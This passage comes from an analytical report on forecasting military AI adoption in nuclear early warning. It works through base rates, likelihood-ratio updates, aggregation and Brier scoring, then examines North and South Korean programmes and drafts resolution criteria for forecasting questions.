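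A vote that could go either way also gives forecasters more reason to answer both questions carefully. If a firebreak agreement has a 10% chance of passing, Question A will be annulled nine times out of ten, so a careless forecast on it will rarely affect a forecaster's score. If the measure has about an even chance of passing, each forecast has about an even chance of being scored.

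## Turning indicators into a probability

A forecaster usually has several indicators at once, along with a rough idea of how often similar systems get built, and has to combine them into one number. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question.
2. Turn their base rates into a starting probability.
3. List the indicators that would bear on the question, with a likelihood ratio for each, before looking for them.
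4. Update the starting probability on what turned up and on what did not.
5. Combine the estimates of several forecasters who worked separately.
6. Record the number, the date and the reasons.
7. Revise it when evidence arrives or the deadline gets closer.
8. Score the forecast when the answer is known.

This section uses the earlier example of whether American missile-warning crews will have used machine learning to classify tracks by the end of 2029. Inputs without a named source are illustrative.

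### Which past cases to start from

Earlier upgrades of warning systems involved the same offices and testing rules as adopting AI would. Their record of meeting announced dates gave a rough base rate of 20%. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has announced a date for a learned classifier.

Nuclear forces have been slow to adopt new technology, which suggests a much lower probability. No public source confirms that any of the nine nuclear-armed states has machine-learning software in a warning centre. That makes 90 state-years without a known case from 2017 to 2026, so the rule of succession gives each state a 1 in 92 chance of adoption per year, or about 3% over the three years to the end of 2029. This is surely too low for the United States, which has published contracts for such software. The estimate also counts only publicly known adoption and treats ten years of caution in one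 state as ten independent pieces of evidence.

Broader military use of machine learning suggests a higher number. Analysts and planners outside the nuclear forces already use it widely, so a forecaster might guess that half of the functions with a development contract in 2024 will have a machine-learning tool in service five years later. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of outcomes to test this guess, and successes get more publicity than abandoned prototypes.

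Whichever reference class a forecaster uses, it has to measure the stage being forecast, because mixing programme restarts with deployments gives a base rate for neither. A 2024 Metaculus question on whether the United States would revive its nuclear cruise missile for the Navy by 2030 stood at 90% and resolved Yes, but restarting a programme is far easier than putting a missile on a ship. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any branch of the U.S. military have hypersonic weapons operationally deployed* set a harder test, requiring weapons in the hands of field units by April 2026. According to its background notes, the Navy's tests aboard the destroyer USS Zumwalt had slipped from 2025 to 2027 or 2028.

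The three classes give 3%, 20% and 50%. Their simple average is 24%, and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a probability of 17%. A starting probability of 20% is therefore defensible, but so is anything from about 10% to 30%.

### Updating on evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. The odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

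Suppose three things happen in 2027. The Space Force awards a large contract for a learned track classifier, as 60% of adopting states and 20% of other states would. A budget line appears for training warning crews on such software (50% of adopters, 25% of others). The Pentagon's inspector general then publishes a report on the warning centre's software that doesn't mention trained models (60% of adopters, 75% of others).

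| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| Contract for a learned classifier | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| Budget line for training crews | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Audit that mentions no trained models | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if each indicator adds information that the others don't. If the budget line is the money for the same contract, it adds nothing new and its ratio should be 1. The final odds are then 0.25 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is a 38% chance of adoption. Counting the contract twice would have added 17 percentage points.

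Most indicators overlap only partly, so the forecaster should compare adopters with non-adopters among states that have already awarded a contract. If 90% of those adopters and 75% of those non-adopters would fund training, the budget line has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 2, and the final estimate is 42%. Indicators can also overlap with the starting probability. A forecaster who set it high because the American military is keen on AI shouldn't then count a general's enthusiastic speech as new evidence.

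The absence of an indicator is also evidence, which is why forecasters list indicators in advance. On the numbers above, 40% of adopters and 80% of non-adopters would publish no contract, so finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If forecasters update only on the evidence they find, their estimates of the probability of adoption will drift upwards, because the absence of a contract is rarely reported.

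The ratios are guesses. If the contract's true ratio were 1.5, the final estimate would be 38%, and if it were 6, it would be 71%. The choice of reference class matters even more because it sets the starting probability. After the same three pieces of evidence, a forecaster who started at 3% would be at 13%, and one who started at 50% would be at 83%. Two people who disagree about the final number should compare their starting points before they argue about the contract.

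The 55% is the probability of adoption. If a question counts only public evidence, the forecast would be much lower because it also has to account for the probability that adoption is disclosed.

### Choosing which events to watch

Forecasters can't track every possible event, and the most dramatic one is often not the most useful to ask about. Conditional trees are designed to find the questions whose answers would most change a forecast. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method in *Conditional Trees* (2024) on the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

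The researchers interviewed 24 people, of whom 21 were specialists in AI or existential risk and three were highly skilled general forecasters. Each participant gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability substantially. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the answers formed a tree with a probability on each branch. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and what probability they would give to extinction if it happened and if it did not.

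Those estimates give each question's value of information, which is how much its answer is expected to change a forecaster's belief. A question has a low value if it asks about an event that would change that belief greatly but almost certainly won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten. Among questions due to settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For questions settling between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

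On a scale where 100% is the most informative a question could be, the best interview question scored only 6.3% and the best platform question 0.28%. The eight raters were also predicting how their own views would change, and nobody can check those predictions until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Because the method is expensive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce one or two questions each, which seems about right for a subject as narrow as missile warning.

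In a tree for the worked example, the forecaster starts at 20% and sees a 28% chance that the classifier contract appears. The estimate rises to 43% if it does and falls to 11% if it does not. If the contract appears, the forecaster might then see an even chance that crews try the software in an exercise by the end of 2028, with adoption at 70% if they do and 16% if they do not. Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates at each split must average to the estimate before it, as these do. When an expert's estimates don't, the expert has usually not thought about what the less exciting answer would imply.

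The tree also shows what a forecaster loses by waiting for near-conclusive evidence. Suppose an auditor would state publicly that crews use trained software in 10% of adopting states and, mistakenly, in 0.5% of non-adopting states. Such a statement would raise the estimate from 20% to 83%, but there is only a 2.4% chance of seeing one. By the measure used earlier for contracts and UN votes, a question about the audit would remove about 6% of the expected squared error, while a question about the less dramatic contract would remove 13%.

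### How forecasters behave on nuclear questions

Several studies have collected forecasts on nuclear subjects from large or carefully chosen groups. None concerned AI in early warning, but they show what to expect when well-informed people make numerical forecasts about nuclear matters.

The most sobering study is *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It draws on three one-day workshops held in 2024 on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The 36 participants included nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four scenarios set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each of six thresholds to the next: the opening incident, 100 further deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use in the region,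 American nuclear use and a nuclear strike on a US state. They discussed their reasoning but did not share their estimates.

Their estimates of all-out nuclear war in one of the Chinese scenarios differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Five steps at 10% each give 1 in 100,000, while five at 1% each give 1 in 10 billion. Kwong and colleagues accept that the smallest estimates all mean much the same thing, but they attribute most of the disagreement to real differences over how escalation works. Expertise made no difference to the estimates. In March 2022, eight skilled forecasters working alone on a narrower question had not agreed much more closely. They put the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month at anywhere from 0.02% to 0.000000005%.

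In discussion, participants stressed how hard it was to predict how a crisis would unfold. But their probability estimates implied, on average, a 70–75% chance that an all-out war would follow the path they each thought most likely, out of 16. Participants chose between five and eight different paths as most likely in each scenario.

Forecasts that break adoption into steps can come out too low for two reasons. The steps might be winning a contract, passing tests, getting certified and reaching the crews. A forecaster who gives each step 80% ends up at 41%, and one who gives each step 50% ends up at 6%, although neither thinks any single step unlikely. A forecaster who pictures the software arriving by that route may also forget others, such as a general command system that starts to handle warning data. It helps to estimate the overall probability directly as well, and to investigate if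 the two estimates are far apart.

Adoption forecasts should still vary much less than forecasts of nuclear war, because militaries have bought new software many times and the probabilities of adoption are far above one in a billion.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the largest survey of specialists, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public gave 10%. The median expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

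The answers about other events are more useful for choosing indicators. The median participant thought that war between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but that a summit between rivals or a North Korean nuclear test would not change it. A forecaster of AI adoption should likewise be willing to give an indicator a ratio of 1, even if it gets a lot of news coverage. Participants also forecast whether all nuclear-armed states would set up fail-safe reviews, on a timetable that implied a decision within three years. Experts put the probability at 15% and superforecasters at 7%. Experts also thought the disaster itself was more likely than superforecasters did.

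No one can yet tell which group is closer to the truth about 2045. Williams and colleagues list older surveys, including one whose forecast period has ended. In that survey, from 2005, 79 specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the next ten years, and none occurred. If 20% was right, there would be no attack four times out of five, so the result is only weak evidence against their forecast.

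Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risks, and the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, studied a narrower question. In *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) report that 20 experts and professional forecasters put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries before 2030 at 1.3%. The group voted the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific the most important driver, and estimated the risk at 3.4% with such a deployment and 1.1% without it. Hu and colleagues linked these estimates, and others about Taiwan, Korea and the South China Sea, in a Bayesian network, a model in which changing one probability updates those that depend on it.

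Deployment would triple the risk of an exchange, but it isn't much help in forecasting one. The chance of a deployment in the network is only about 5%, so learning whether one happens would remove about 0.2% of the expected squared error in the forecast of an exchange. Policymakers may still be right to worry about deployment, because Washington decides whether it happens.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows one route to war and leaves out others, including failures of early-warning systems. They are reassured that their estimate is close to the 1% from an earlier, larger survey by Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same organisation helped run both projects and forecasters with similar training and reading tend to make similar estimates.

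### Combining several forecasters

Wehsener and colleagues reported medians, while Hu and colleagues used the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very high estimates. The geometric mean works well at 1.3%, but at the higher probabilities that matter for adoption, the geometric means for Yes and No can add up to well under 100%. If five forecasters give 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%, the geometric mean is 19% for Yes and 66% for No, a total of 85%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids this problem and gives 23%, compared with a median of 20% and an ordinary average of 29%.

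Keeping the estimates separate until everyone has written one down matters more than the choice among these. Discussion is useful after that, as long as people explain which part of the calculation they disagree about. In the worked example, one forecaster could estimate 13% and another 83% while agreeing on every piece of evidence.

Kwong and colleagues urge forecasters to round nuclear-use estimates to one significant figure at most, and to show how uncertain they are. They also suggest giving decision-makers the range of individual estimates behind a consensus, and asking advisers which path they have in mind. Rounding to one significant figure would be excessive for adoption, where the difference between 20% and 25% can matter. But "55%" alone gives the wrong impression of how certain the forecast is. It is much more honest to write "About 55%, with individual estimates from 15% to 80%,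 mostly because of different starting points."

### Do forecasts of military AI run low?

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI, which could be a reason to raise every number above. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. One reason for the underestimates was that progress sped up in 2024, and many people, including Todd, assumed it would fall back halfway towards the older trend.

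Other forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on most other tests, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill.

Todd's results matter for early warning because forecasters made smaller errors about what people do with AI than about what AI can do. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and people used it for 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

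One forecast of military uptake can be checked. In 2022, the professional forecasters who made estimates about neural networks in NC3 also forecast when the United States would put offensive weapons on an uncrewed naval vessel outside tests and exercises. The median forecast was September 2025, with a 25% chance before May 2024 and a 75% chance before November 2027 (Wehsener and colleagues). The Navy's Middle East fleet fired small attack drones from an uncrewed boat in October 2023, but that was an exercise (Binnie, *US 5th Fleet arms USV with loitering munitions*). In April 2026, the chair of a Senate Armed Services panel complained that the Navy appeared to be late (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). On 12 July, three armed drone boats struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First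 Time*, describes this as the first confirmed combat use of such vessels by the United States, and Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, also calls it a first.

So the forecasters were, if anything, up to ten months too early. The gap could be smaller, because the question was about fielding armed boats and a quieter deployment may have come before the strike. Either way, the date falls well inside their range. This is a single case, and a drone boat doesn't need machine learning, so it can't show that forecasts of military AI overestimate progress. It does give some reason to doubt that they underestimate it, as forecasts of mathematics scores did.

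A better test, which will take years, is a question Metaculus opened in 2025 on when any G-20 country will field lethal AI weapons that act without human approval. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was May 2031, with the middle half of the probability between 2029 and 2037. If a G-20 country fields such weapons in 2027, that would suggest Todd's correction applies to weapons as well.

Until then, the size of the correction should depend on what is holding a system back. Testing, certification and trust are the main obstacles for a learned track classifier, so better AI helps only a little, perhaps by making software cheaper to write and check. Raising the starting probability from 20% to 25% seems reasonable, and increases the final estimate in the worked example from 55% to 62%. The correction should be larger for decision support, because a tool that condenses thousands of reports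 for a leader's advisers was impractical until language models became good, and staff can start using one without waiting for a new radar or ground system.

### Recording, revising and scoring

A useful record has the date, the exact question, the reference classes, the starting probability, and each indicator with its ratio and source. It also notes which indicators overlap. Without this record, a forecaster who returns a year later can't tell whether a new trade article describes a new contract or the old one.

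Forecasts sometimes need revising even when there is no news. If a ministry had a 20% chance of publishing a contract within three years and the first year passes without one, the chance for the remaining two years is about 14%, assuming the risk is spread evenly. Estimates of secret adoption should fall more slowly. Reviewing forecasts on fixed dates, such as the release of the budget or the commander's yearly testimony, makes forecasters less likely to revise only when the news is exciting.

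Once a question resolves, forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast (a number from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus forecasters gave a 78% chance to an American pledge on human control. That question resolved Yes, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.78)² = 0.048. The 1% forecasts on the companion questions about Russia and China, which resolved No, score 0.0001 each.

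The average of the three scores is 0.016, which looks very good but depends heavily on two last-minute forecasts. A forecaster who matched those three scores but gave 95% to the fourth question, about other nuclear-armed states, would have scored 0.90 on it when it resolved No. The average over all four would then be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

Even when questions are well drafted, it takes many of them to separate skill from luck. For example, one forecaster might correctly give each of a set of independent events a 20% chance, while another gives each 5%. After five questions, the overconfident forecaster has a 33% chance of having the better Brier score, because that is the chance that none of the events happens. The chance is still 21% after 20 questions and falls to about 3% after 100. A forecaster with an excellent Brier score on five resolved nuclear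 questions may be very good, or may just have predicted No most of the time.

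## The Korean Peninsula

North Korea is probably the hardest of the nine nuclear-armed states to forecast because it publishes no procurement records and holds no open hearings. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it announces contracts and target years for its military AI. A forecast about the North has to account for the South's systems, because they are meant to find and destroy the North's missiles and, if war comes, its leaders.

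### What the North has put in writing

North Korea's ruling Workers' Party held its ninth congress in February 2026. In QOSHE's *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), the political scientist Khang Vu reports that the congress emphasised AI in the armed forces for the first time. The plan covers every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates the nuclear missiles. Officials have to work towards the goals a congress sets, so the plan is better evidence than a general's speech. But it doesn't single out missile warning, and it is so broad that officials could follow it by developing only drones. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 for AI in early warning seems about right (illustrative, like every probability and ratio for the North's behaviour below).

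In May, South Korea's unification ministry reported that North Korea had revised its constitution. According to *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), by the Washington think tank ISW, the new Article 89 explicitly gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission. It also raises the possibility that Kim will delegate the authority to use them to a "state nuclear command organization". ISW says North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in this context.

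ISW translates the article as saying that the chairman "may" delegate, but writes "should" in its discussion. Because "may" gives permission while "should" is close to an instruction, anyone resolving a forecasting question on this clause would need the Korean text. "May" is the more likely reading, since a constitution that told Kim to give up control would be out of character. ISW doubts that Kim is willing to delegate in practice. Two months before the revision came out, Vu already described delegation to field commanders as North Korean policy, which seems too confident.

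The third text is North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces. If an enemy attack endangers the command system over those forces, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026), from the specialist website 38 North, describes the law as allowing "potential preemptive and automatic nuclear use".

### A machine or a standing order

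A machine could carry out the 2022 clause. Sensors would register explosions or a loss of contact with Pyongyang, and software would send the launch order. People could also carry it out under a standing order to fire if they lose contact with the leadership. British submarine commanders similarly carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if the government has been destroyed.

The standing order is the better reading. A plan decided in advance sounds like written orders for officers, and the new constitution names an organisation of people to receive the authority. A state with a machine that could launch by itself would have less need to delegate to anyone. However, Kim may trust a machine more than a general, because a machine can't join a coup. North Korea also gains if its enemies believe in the machine, for the reason Schwartz and Horowitz give about credible threats, and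 it loses nothing by leaving the word vague. An illustrative split is 90% for a standing order and 10% for some kind of machine.

Even the 10% is mostly irrelevant to AI, because a device that sends an order after two hours of silence is conventional automation that needs only a clock and a few rules. The word "automatically" should therefore be given a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence of machine learning.

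AI could matter more in judging whether the clause has been triggered. Somebody, perhaps in a damaged bunker with most of the telephone lines cut, has to decide whether the command system is in danger, which is a form of attack assessment. Vu imagines AI-enabled missiles that retaliate on their own after losing contact with the leadership, and warns that they could mistake a temporary communications failure for a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders before they can order retaliation. Vu presents this as a danger of future policy and doesn't report that any such system exists.

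### Weapons that state media say use AI

In October 2026 North Korea said that two weapons used AI.

On 3 October North Korea fired a hypersonic missile that flew more than 700 kilometres. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said that AI let the missile change its flight path at low altitude and that there was "no way to avoid" it, according to New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026). Seoul replied that the allies could have intercepted it. Both governments had obvious motives for their claims, and neither claim was tested because nobody tried to shoot the missile down. Aviation Week's *North Korea Claims 'AI-Enabled' Hypersonic Missile Capability* (2026) describes the weapon as an intermediate-range strategic missile, so it may well be meant to carry a nuclear warhead.

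On 15 October North Korea tested a torpedo called Zam-2.0, which it said used AI for target detection and guidance. ABC News' *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026) notes that state media did not explain what they meant by AI. Some experts quoted in the article think North Korea is improving its guidance software but doubt that its weapons can do anything as advanced as choosing their own targets.

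Reddy (2026) reports in *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* that Kim toured munitions factories from 16 to 18 September and asked for AI and automation in modernising weapons. North Korea apparently produced no AI weapon that month. It tested hypersonic missiles on 20 September, but the AI claim was about the October launch. At the end of October Kim said that high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026), which also lists a test of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025.

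All of these statements concern software that steers a weapon or finds its target. Such software operates only after someone has decided to fire, and it doesn't help leaders judge whether the country is under attack. The torpedo is easier to miscount as early warning, because a search for "AI" and "detection" would return it, much as a search of Chinese tenders returns a cybersecurity platform. The missile would cause a different problem, because the wording that IST and Metaculus used in 2022 includes optimising missile trajectories. An adjudicator applying that wording to North Korea might have to count Kim Yo Jong's claim as AI in nuclear command and control.

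North Korea's claims about AI in weapons are very weak evidence about whether it is adopting AI in early warning. If it would make such claims with 90% probability when adopting AI in warning, and with 80% probability otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Even that ratio partly counts the party congress twice, so a ratio of 1 is better.

### What the North can see

Early-warning software needs sensor data to be useful. North Korea's air-defence radars are largely old Soviet designs, and it has no known satellite that watches for missile launches. The reconnaissance satellite it put into orbit in November 2023 photographs fixed places, which doesn't help once a missile is in the air.

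In March 2025 state media published photographs of Kim inspecting a large jet with a radar dome on its back, North Korea's first known early-warning aircraft. South Korea's military thought it looked cumbersome and easy to shoot down, and suspected some of its parts came from Russia. An airborne radar can detect low-flying aircraft and cruise missiles that hills and the horizon hide from radar on the ground, so the aircraft addresses a gap. But a single aircraft can't stay in the air all day, and the photographs don't show whether its radar works.

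More is public about the command system, though all of it comes from North Korea's own reports. In 2023 state media named an integrated system for managing nuclear weapons, *Haekbangashoe*, or "nuclear trigger". In April 2024 they described a drill in which rocket units responded to a national alarm called *Hwasan*, or "volcano", by moving to a nuclear counterattack posture. 38 North's article cites exercises of this kind as a sign of advanced proficiency in command and in authenticating orders. That is a generous conclusion, since outsiders know of these drills mostly from propaganda. The reports don't indicate whether software raises the alarm or, if it does, what software is used.

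Short distances may also limit the demand for better software. On 20 August 2026, North Korea fired about ten short-range missiles that flew 300 to 320 kilometres and peaked at 90 kilometres (ISW 2026). An object takes about 2¼ minutes to fall from that height, so the whole flight lasted roughly four and a half minutes. A South Korean ballistic missile would need about as long to reach Pyongyang from a similar distance. In the earlier American example, detection and assessment took 10 minutes and the launch order another 8. Even if software cut assessment to a few seconds, Kim would hardly have time to decide on anything.

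A cruise missile needs over 20 minutes to cover the same 300 kilometres, so Kim has more time if a radar detects it. Software that picks a small, low-flying object out of radar clutter could therefore be useful. Warning could also help Kim reach a bunker or start transferring authority to the nuclear command organisation. But for the fastest attacks, preparing retaliation in advance makes more sense than improving the warning, and North Korea's law and constitution provide for this.

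### Motives and obstacles

North Korea's main motive for adopting AI is fear of a decapitation strike. ISW links the delegation clause to two South Korean plans, one for precision strikes on missile launchers and one for strikes on the North's leadership. Vu adds that after the American operations in Venezuela and Iran, Pyongyang would have to consider an attempt on its leaders highly likely in a war.

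Vu lists chips, electricity, data and sensors as obstacles to North Korea's use of AI. Export controls limit its supply of advanced processors despite some smuggling, and in 2024 it generated only 4.2% as much electricity as South Korea. The data it can get from Russia's war in Ukraine come mostly from fighting on land, so its air force, navy and nuclear forces would have to train their software on simulations.

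Shortages of chips and power seem to matter less here than Vu suggests. They are serious obstacles to training a large language model, but a program that sorts radar tracks into missiles, aircraft and birds is tiny by comparison, and an engineer could train it on a few ordinary computers. Shortages of sensors and data are much harder to overcome. North Korea can record its own frequent missile launches, but it has few if any recordings of the stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles that would probably lead an attack on its leadership. A classifier would therefore be weakest at identifying these weapons, which Kim fears most.

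This forecast estimates the probability that North Korean warning crews will be using learned software by the end of 2029. The earlier count of state-years with no publicly known adoption gave about 3%, but the estimate starts at 5% to allow for North Korea's secrecy. The party congress has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The delegation clause has a ratio of 1.2 because it confirms the fear but also provides a remedy that needs no software. Together they raise the estimate to about 9%.

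A direct question about adoption would be almost useless. If real adoption had a 3% chance of becoming public in time, and there were a 1% chance of a false report, the right forecast would be 1.2%, with more than three-quarters of that coming from false reports. A question about what state media say is more practical.

### South Korea's systems

In December 2025 the defence firm Hanwha Systems won a contract worth 93.7 billion won, then about $65 million, to upgrade the Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System, the network South Korean and American commanders use to run combined operations. *South Korean Military-AI Integration* (Choi, 2026) reports that the upgrade will add AI-based situation analysis and automated decision support, and that the military aims to have it working by 2029. Seoul hopes to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States in 2028. If both dates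 hold, South Korean generals will run combined operations for about a year before the upgrade is ready.

The contract is more than thirty times the size of the one Etegent won for American missile warning, and its purpose is clearer. It shows that learned decision support on the peninsula has reached the contract stage, assuming "AI-based" has its usual meaning. But it is not yet evidence of AI in early warning. The system is a general command network that may also carry warning data, which is one of the hard cases in the definition, and Choi cites no document that names missile warning among the data the AI will process.

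Seoul also plans to use AI in all three parts of its strategy for countering North Korean missiles. In the Kill Chain, which would strike launchers before they fire, AI would identify and track targets and speed up the decision to strike. Its intended uses in missile defence include predicting trajectories, assigning interceptors, fusing sensor data and reducing false alarms. In Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, the plan for responding to a missile attack, AI would manage the target list and assess damage.

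Fusing sensor data and reducing false alarms are early-warning functions, so a South Korean missile-defence centre that aims to use AI for them might do so before the nuclear-armed state it watches. But Choi's source for these aims is a 2022 article in the military's own newspaper, so they are best treated as requirements until a contract or test is found.

Money is available for the work, and the 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence, targeting and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, four times the previous year's. Not all of the visible activity is relevant to early warning. In October the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI research hubs. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the hub will train robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and look for hazardous chemicals.

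A law could eventually make this programme easier to follow, or at least set rules for it. South Korea's general AI law does not cover defence, so in December 2025 the government planned to submit a separate Defence AI Framework Act to the National Assembly in the first quarter of 2026 and have it passed in the second. It missed that schedule. *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026) reports that the defence ministry was still promising to pursue the law in early September. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that most AI rules should go into existing laws, but that defence and national security need a law of their own (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). No defence AI act was in force in early November 2026. By then, members had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in the current Assembly, so a forecaster should look for a bill with defence in its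 title and a number in the Assembly's own register, rather than search for "AI bill".

### How the South's speed could change the North

Suppose a North Korean crew needs 20 minutes to drive a launcher out of a tunnel, prepare it and fire, including 8 minutes to get the order from Pyongyang. If the South needs 30 minutes to find, identify and hit the launcher, the crew fires first. If AI cuts the South's time to 15 minutes, the launcher is destroyed while the crew waits for permission. A crew with authority to fire on its own could do so in 12 minutes, before the South's strike.

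These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster allied targeting creates pressure for delegation. Automation could save the same minutes. Choi describes a related danger, that Pyongyang may escalate early, while it still has weapons to use, if it believes the South's AI could find and destroy its arsenal.

The North can also respond in several ways that need neither delegation nor AI, such as building more launchers, hiding them better or preparing them in advance. 38 North estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and could make 7 to 18 more a year. A larger arsenal is harder to destroy in one strike. ISW thinks Kim has been prioritizing survivability and mobility. But scattered launchers are also more likely to lose touch with headquarters, which is another reason to delegate.

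Delegation seems a much more likely way to save those 8 minutes than automation. It requires few resources, the constitution already provides for it, and Kim could wait until a crisis to do it. Automation would have to be ready beforehand, and Kim would have to trust it every day of the year. Allied speed therefore supports a higher estimate for delegated authority, but only a slightly higher one for AI in early warning.

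North Korea's actions depend on how well it believes the South's software works, which may differ from its real performance. 38 North's article urges Seoul to build an AI-driven "kill web" that cuts the time between detecting a launcher and hitting it to almost nothing. Publishing this goal could frighten Pyongyang years before any of the system works. Choi would balance the speed with shared American and South Korean safeguards and, as far as possible, crisis communications with the North, and thinks AI monitoring of the border could reduce false alerts. But the North's fear predates these plans. Its law on automatic retaliation dates from 2022, before the South signed the command-system contract, so forecasters shouldn't attribute all of the North's later actions to AI.

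### Three questions

State media's words are public on the day they appear, so a question about them avoids the disclosure problem entirely.

> **Will North Korean state media claim by the end of 2028 that AI helps the country detect attacks or command its nuclear forces?**
>
> This resolves Yes if, between 1 February 2027 and 31 December 2028, the Korean Central News Agency, the newspaper *Rodong Sinmun* or Korean Central Television reports that North Korea has tested, possesses or uses a system in which AI detects or tracks incoming aircraft or missiles, judges whether the country is under attack, or helps to command nuclear weapons. The report must use a Korean term for artificial intelligence or machine learning. Statements by Kim Jong Un or Kim Yo Jong count if one of the three outlets carries them. Calls for future work do not count, and neither do reports of AI that only guides a missile,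 torpedo or drone or finds targets for one. The claim need not be true. The Korean text prevails over any translation. Two people who read Korean and have made no forecast on the question decide from archived copies, and a third breaks a tie. If nobody has found a qualifying report by 31 January 2029, the question resolves No.

An illustrative estimate is 15%. The three claims in the press reports above, about drones, a missile and a torpedo, all concern weapons. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 5 chance that the next such claim will be about warning or command, and a 43% chance that at least one of the next three will. The 43% is too high because the rule doesn't account for North Korea's motives. The country shows off weapons to frighten people and gains less from praising its radars. The early-warning aircraft is the main reason not to go much lower than 15%, since a caption mentioning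 AI would be unsurprising if Kim inspects it again. A Yes should barely change estimates of real adoption, and the question is worth asking mainly because so many people will misread such a claim.

For South Korea, it is possible to ask about the system itself.

> **Will the AI upgrade of the US–South Korean combined command system be in service by the end of 2029?**
>
> This resolves Yes if staff at a South Korean or combined headquarters use the upgraded Allied Korea Joint Command and Control System, or a system that replaces it, for daily operations on at least one day up to 31 December 2029. On that day, the system must include at least one working function that an official source describes as AI and that analyses the military situation or recommends options. Trials, acceptance tests and exercises do not count. Forecasting runs from 1 February 2027 to 31 December 2029. Evidence must come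 from the South Korean defence ministry, its procurement agency, the National Assembly or US forces in Korea, and must be public by 31 December 2030. If no such evidence has appeared by then, including because the government cancelled the project, the answer is No. If official sources conflict, the more specific one prevails. Two people with no forecast on the question, at least one of whom reads Korean, decide the outcome and publish their reasons, and a third breaks a tie.

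Under this wording, an official description of the software as "AI" is sufficient, unlike in the American question drafted earlier. This compromise is deliberate because the question is meant to track whether the promised product arrives, and Korean officials will probably describe it only as "AI".

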